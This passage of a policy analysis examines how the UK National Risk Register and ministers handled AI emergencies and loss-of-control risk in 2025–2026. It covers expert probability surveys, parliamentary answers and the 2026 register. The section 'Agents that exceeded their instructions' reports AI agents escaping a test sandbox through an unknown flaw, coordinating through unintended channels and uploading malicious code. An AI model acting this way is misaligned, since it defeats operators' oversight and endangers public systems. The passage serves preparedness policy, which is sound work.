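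For AI, the government largely did not meet the Centre's request for a 15–25-year assessment that included extreme risks. The 20-year exercise comes close to that period, but it leaves organisations to do the long-range thinking themselves. The government's own AI entry has no stated time horizon and does not cover an extreme outcome.

The Centre had also asked for a register that could adapt quickly. Officials now update the classified assessment of acute risks several times a year. But the UK Government calls the Chronic Risks Analysis a snapshot and plans to publish the next one before the end of the current Parliament, which could run until 2029. According to the AI entry, the computing power used to train AI models doubles every three to four months. At that rate, it would grow 64-fold to 256-fold in two years.

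## The dispute over listing AI as an emergency, late 2025 to 2026

### The Centre's plan for AI incidents

On 25 September 2025, eleven weeks after the government published the Chronic Risks Analysis, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience released a report on how well Britain could handle a serious AI security incident, such as the disruption of critical infrastructure or the misuse of a powerful model. *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, Gevao's summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, quotes the Centre's conclusion that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". Existing safeguards relied heavily on voluntary commitments by AI companies, which the Centre called "imperfect and fragile".

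In 2023 the Centre had mainly described ways in which AI could worsen familiar emergencies. It now wanted a separate framework for AI, modelled on the government's approach to biological security, with four objectives:

- Anticipation: the government obtains information about threats from the most advanced AI and uses it to assess risks and write scenarios.
- Prevention: government and companies manage the known threats in proportion to the danger.
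- Preparation: the whole of society, including the leading AI companies, regularly tests and improves its response.
- Response: the government has strong legal powers to make AI companies act quickly during an acute incident.

An entry in the National Risk Register would help with anticipation and preparation by giving hospitals, councils and companies a scenario to rehearse, but it would give ministers no new powers. The Centre wanted those powers included in an AI bill that the government was thought to be drafting. Under its proposal, ministers could demand information from AI companies in a crisis, direct their actions and, if necessary, restrict access to their models. Companies would also have to report serious incidents so that officials could respond in time.

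The Civil Contingencies Act already lets ministers make emergency regulations, but only in the most serious emergencies, and in the first hours of an AI incident nobody may know whether it is that serious. A separate power over AI companies could set a lower bar. A minister could then cut British customers off from an American model, but still could not easily stop it running on servers in the United States.

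The Centre cited COVID-19 to argue that governments should prepare for unlikely events with severe effects, so its argument does not require an AI disaster to be probable. In a hypothetical case, preparations cost £50 million a year and would prevent a tenth of the damage from a £50 billion incident. They would save £5 billion if the incident happened, so they would be worth the money if its yearly chance was above 1%. A sceptic can accept this reasoning and still reject the spending because they put the chance at 1 in 10,000 or doubt that anyone yet knows which preparations would work.

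Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) had already made a similar case specifically for loss of control. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND, they called for emergency response protocols. They were concerned that essential services increasingly depend on AI, so a critical failure in an advanced model could spread through several services and expose weaknesses elsewhere.

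### Putting numbers on AI

Also in 2025, Good Ancestors, an Australian advocacy organisation, asked 64 experts to apply the British register's method to five threats from AI. The experts gave loss of control a 10–20% chance of causing at least "moderate" harm within five years, which would score 4 for likelihood on the British register. If the risk is constant, that is about 2.1–4.4% a year.

The level of harm is harder to translate to the British scale. In the British register, a moderate impact means 41 to 200 deaths or a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds. If the Australian experts meant harm of that size, they were describing a serious emergency but far smaller than a pandemic. Australia also has less than half of Britain's population, so an AI failure that affected the same share of people in both countries would be more likely to reach a fixed threshold for deaths in Britain.

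"At least moderate" also covers everything from a week of disruption in a hospital system to a national catastrophe, whereas the register scores one scenario at a time. Suppose an expert's 15% consisted of a 12% chance of moderate harm, 2.5% of significant harm and 0.5% of catastrophic harm. Those outcomes would score 4, 3 and 2 for likelihood, and 3, 4 and 5 for impact. The same opinion could therefore put the dot in three places, and officials would have to decide which outcome was the reasonable worst case. The 10–20% also can't go straight into a calculation like the one about a £50 billion incident, because most of that probability may be for much less costly events.

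The term "loss of control" is vague. One expert may picture a software agent that deletes a company's records, and another a system that copies itself across thousands of computers and resists being shut down. If the first puts the probability at 20% and the second at 2%, the average of 11% is not an estimate for either event. British officials try to avoid this problem by writing the scenario before they score it.

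The figure may also be too high. People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to study its dangers and to take part in such a survey, and Good Ancestors campaigns on the subject, so a high figure helps its case. Even if the experts overestimated the chance tenfold, the true range would be 1–2%, which scores 3. If they overestimated it a hundredfold, the range would be 0.1–0.2% over five years. That falls in the lowest band, but the yearly chance would still be 20 to 40 times the rough threshold of 1 in 100,000 that officials used for the classified assessment. The study is weak evidence of where loss of control belongs on the matrix, but somewhat better evidence that the risk deserves a formal assessment.

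*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study associated with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), surveyed a larger group of 272 international experts. It used the Delphi method, in which experts typically answer questions in rounds, see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. This reduces the influence of the most confident speaker, but the results still depend on who was invited, and experts can converge on a wrong answer. The survey could help officials choose which AI scenario to write first, but to score that scenario on the register's matrix, they must compare it with floods and power cuts.

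Some people who build AI give much more alarming figures. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%, in a post quoted in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. If the risk is spread evenly, 10% over ten years is about 5.1% over five, which would place extinction in the same square of the matrix as the pandemic scenario. Hubinger gave the number as a personal view. It shows how worried a well-placed researcher is, but officials could not check it as they would check a department's evidence.

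### The government's answer in February 2026

Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, asked the Cabinet Office in February 2026 whether the next edition of the register would include loss-of-control scenarios, according to Parallel Parliament, which reproduces the full reply. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied on 25 February without saying yes or no. He wrote that the government kept all the register's scenarios under review, that the 2025 edition referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that the Chronic Risks Analysis also covered it. He added that the science department's unpublished AI Risk Register included loss-of-control scenarios.

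Ministers acknowledged the danger in answers published on Parallel Parliament. In November 2025, Baroness Lloyd of Effra told the House of Lords that the possibility of artificial superintelligence "must be taken seriously" and named loss of control as one of the AI Security Institute's subjects. When an MP asked how departments were coordinating their preparations for loss of control, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied on 5 March 2026 that many experts took the possibility seriously and pointed to the Institute's research. Such research can improve a future scenario, but it does not provide instructions for a hospital to follow during an incident.

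There is a good case for leaving loss of control over AI off the register. The House of Lords Library notes that experts have identified theoretical routes to it but its likelihood and impact are uncertain. Emergency planners need to know roughly how many people would be hurt and how long services would be down, and invented figures could draw money away from better-understood dangers. Local responders also deal mainly with consequences. If taps run dry, a council must bring in water tankers whether the cause is a burst main, a criminal or an AI system. The register already has entries for failures of water, power and communications. Specialists can also discuss dangerous details more frankly in an internal document than in a public one.

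However, Jarvis's answer weakens the claim that the subject is too uncertain to write scenarios about, because officials have already written some. Those scenarios may be too vague to score, but an expert review like the one every entry in the classified assessment receives could determine whether they are. Water companies and hospitals cannot plan around the scenarios while they remain unpublished.

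The argument about common consequences is stronger, but it covers only part of the response. Water tankers would help people after an AI system had disrupted the water supply, but responders would also need to find out where the system was running, persuade its developer to shut it down and keep other services going if they depended on the same model. Someone would have to prepare for those tasks, and a register entry would normally make a department responsible for identifying them.

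According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyber attacks and epidemics as possible emergencies that require monitoring and prevention. In September 2025, a Chinese standards committee issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services. China's example shows that a government can treat AI as an emergency without first settling how likely one is. This is not evidence that China is better prepared, because a government can list a risk without having a tested plan for it.

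### What changed in the July 2026 edition

Darren Jones, Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister, presented the 2026 register to Parliament on 14 July. In opposition, he had complained that the 2023 edition barely mentioned AI. Jones said AI gave criminals new ways to carry out cyber attacks and also offered "huge opportunities" for the economy and security. The Cabinet Office linked the new cyber entries to AI rapidly becoming more sophisticated and widespread.

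The Cabinet Office put the number of new risks at seven, but its press release and guide together name eight:

- a cyber attack on data infrastructure
- a cyber attack on water infrastructure
- a cyber attack on police systems
- national disruption to data infrastructure
- digital resilience failure
- interference in the democratic process
- significant disruption to the criminal justice system
- accidental damage to the national gas transmission network

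None of these is an entry on loss of control, and the UK government still gives AI as an example of a chronic risk in the accompanying guide.

In the water scenario, an attacker gets into the systems that run a water company's equipment and releases destructive malware, leaving the company unable to monitor or control them. Recovery could take several months. In the data scenario, an attacker steals information from one or more data centres that house servers for many customers. Disaster recovery takes days to weeks, and restoring the information could take years. The attack on police systems compromises investigations and cuts officers off from intelligence, with the worst effects lasting several days. Infosecurity Magazine reports that all three have a likelihood of 5–25% and a moderate impact. The Australian experts' estimate for loss of control would fall in the same likelihood and impact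 bands, although the government assesses attacks over two years and the Australian figure covers five.

The entry on digital resilience failure also shows that wide uncertainty is not enough to keep a risk off the register. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the government puts the likelihood of such a failure anywhere from 1% to more than 25%, and its impact anywhere from moderate to catastrophic. The entry draws on the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty software update disabled computers around the world, and covers the loss of communications, emergency services, transport, border control and financial systems. Unlike digital failure, loss of control had no recent large-scale precedent as of July 2026.

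The government considered AI mainly through its effect on other risks. It wrote in the guide that AI can automate cyber attacks, make them faster and more efficient, and lower the barrier to entry for attackers. Departments must show how chronic risks worsen acute ones, and this rule applies to AI too. For the attack on a water company, for example, officials might ask whether AI lets less skilled criminals attempt it or shortens the time between the break-in and the loss of supply. The answers could change the scenario, its likelihood or its impact.

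This rule should catch much of what the Centre asked for in 2023, but readers may not be able to see the result in the scores. If AI raised the two-year chance of an attack from 6% to 24%, the likelihood score would still be 4. The rule also works only where a suitable acute risk exists. Digital resilience failure is probably the closest match for an AI system that causes damage without an attacker behind it. But a plan based on CrowdStrike's faulty update would miss one of the main difficulties, which is that an AI system may look for another way in when engineers block it.

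The UK Government's July progress report on the Resilience Action Plan had the same emphasis. It discussed AI's risks to the economy, jobs and social trust, along with cyber attacks and realistic fake videos. These are mostly harms that people cause with AI or that build up as its use spreads. Within weeks, ministers had to deal with incidents in which AI agents had taken harmful actions that nobody had asked for.

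### Agents that exceeded their instructions

In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament on 7 September that AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended in several incidents over the summer. OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute had each reported at least one. The operators had given an agent a task and left it to work for hours or days with little or no supervision. One agent used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In another case, hundreds of agents coordinated for several days through unintended channels. Some agents reached real-world systems or tried to get people to act for them, for instance by uploading malicious code to the internet.

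Narayan also gave reasons for caution. All the incidents began in testing or development, in some cases after staff had deliberately weakened the safeguards. Some test environments were misconfigured, and some tasks were impossible to complete as instructed. Some models had been told that they were in a simulation and continued to act on that assumption after they reached the real internet. Narayan thought that existing security practices and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents, but also said that the organisations affected had all met their countries' cyber security standards. Both can be true if the standards do not require the best available practice, but then meeting them protects a company less than it might assume.

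These incidents are evidence that agents can get past controls and act on outside systems against their operators' wishes, but they do not indicate how likely a national emergency is. Narayan reported no deaths and no loss of essential services, and the agents were not in ordinary use. Officials can still use these real sequences of events to build a scenario for the register, asking what would have happened if the same agents had reached a hospital network and how long it would have taken someone to notice.

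The pace of change makes the question more urgent. Narayan cited the AI Security Institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well ahead of that trend. If the doubling continued for two years, the period over which the register assesses attacks, models could complete tasks about 28 times longer. Longer tasks do not translate directly into more damage, but a scenario based on the agents of summer 2026 could soon be out of date.

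Narayan announced £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and one to build the government's ability to respond to incidents involving AI agents. In March, Narayan had answered questions as a junior minister in the science department. The September statement came from the Cabinet Office, which also publishes the register.

The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes more work that the government announced on 12 October. The AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, would examine how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. Ministers would consider how organisations could identify and report serious incidents and near misses. They would also explore using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from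 loss of control, which they defined as autonomous systems evading human oversight.

The Cabinet Office also argued that special preparations were necessary because a major incident involving AI agents could unfold faster and more widely than the emergencies that governments are designed to handle, and would require "new expertise and capabilities". This is close to the critics' argument, because if existing capabilities are not enough, the entries for power cuts and cyber attacks cannot fully stand in for an AI scenario. The government could reply that a specialist team should fill the gap and that most local planners have no part in its work, although an incident that spread quickly through hospitals and utilities would involve those planners too.

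The October measures moved towards the Centre's aims for preparation and incident reporting, but ministers were still exploring the legal changes. In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in the country's approach to AI, including the lack of statutory powers to access models, of mandatory incident reporting and of a power to stop dangerous activity. The Centre had asked for similar powers 14 months earlier. At the end of the month the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI could soon operate without human control. He was concerned that systems able to improve themselves might remove people from the process, and he proposed urgent international agreement (Woollacott, 2026, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*).

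### Plans for 2027

The government is also reviewing the method behind the classified assessment. In the July progress report, it said that the review would consider using several scenarios for each risk and that changes would follow from 2027. This could allow the assessment to cover AI without a new entry. For example, a cyber attack could have one scenario in which people direct every step and another in which AI agents continue after their operators lose control of them. Officials could then give each scenario its own likelihood, impact and list of response capabilities.

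The change would help less with an incident that starts with an accident in an AI laboratory, because an entry on cyber attacks covers deliberate acts. Officials would have to add such accidents to an entry on digital failure or create a new entry. They set the terms of the review before Narayan's statement on the summer's incidents. The published aims concern vulnerable people, sound analysis and multiple scenarios, and include no specific commitment on AI. A separate review of the Civil Contingencies Act, which contains the general emergency powers, is due to report in March 2027.
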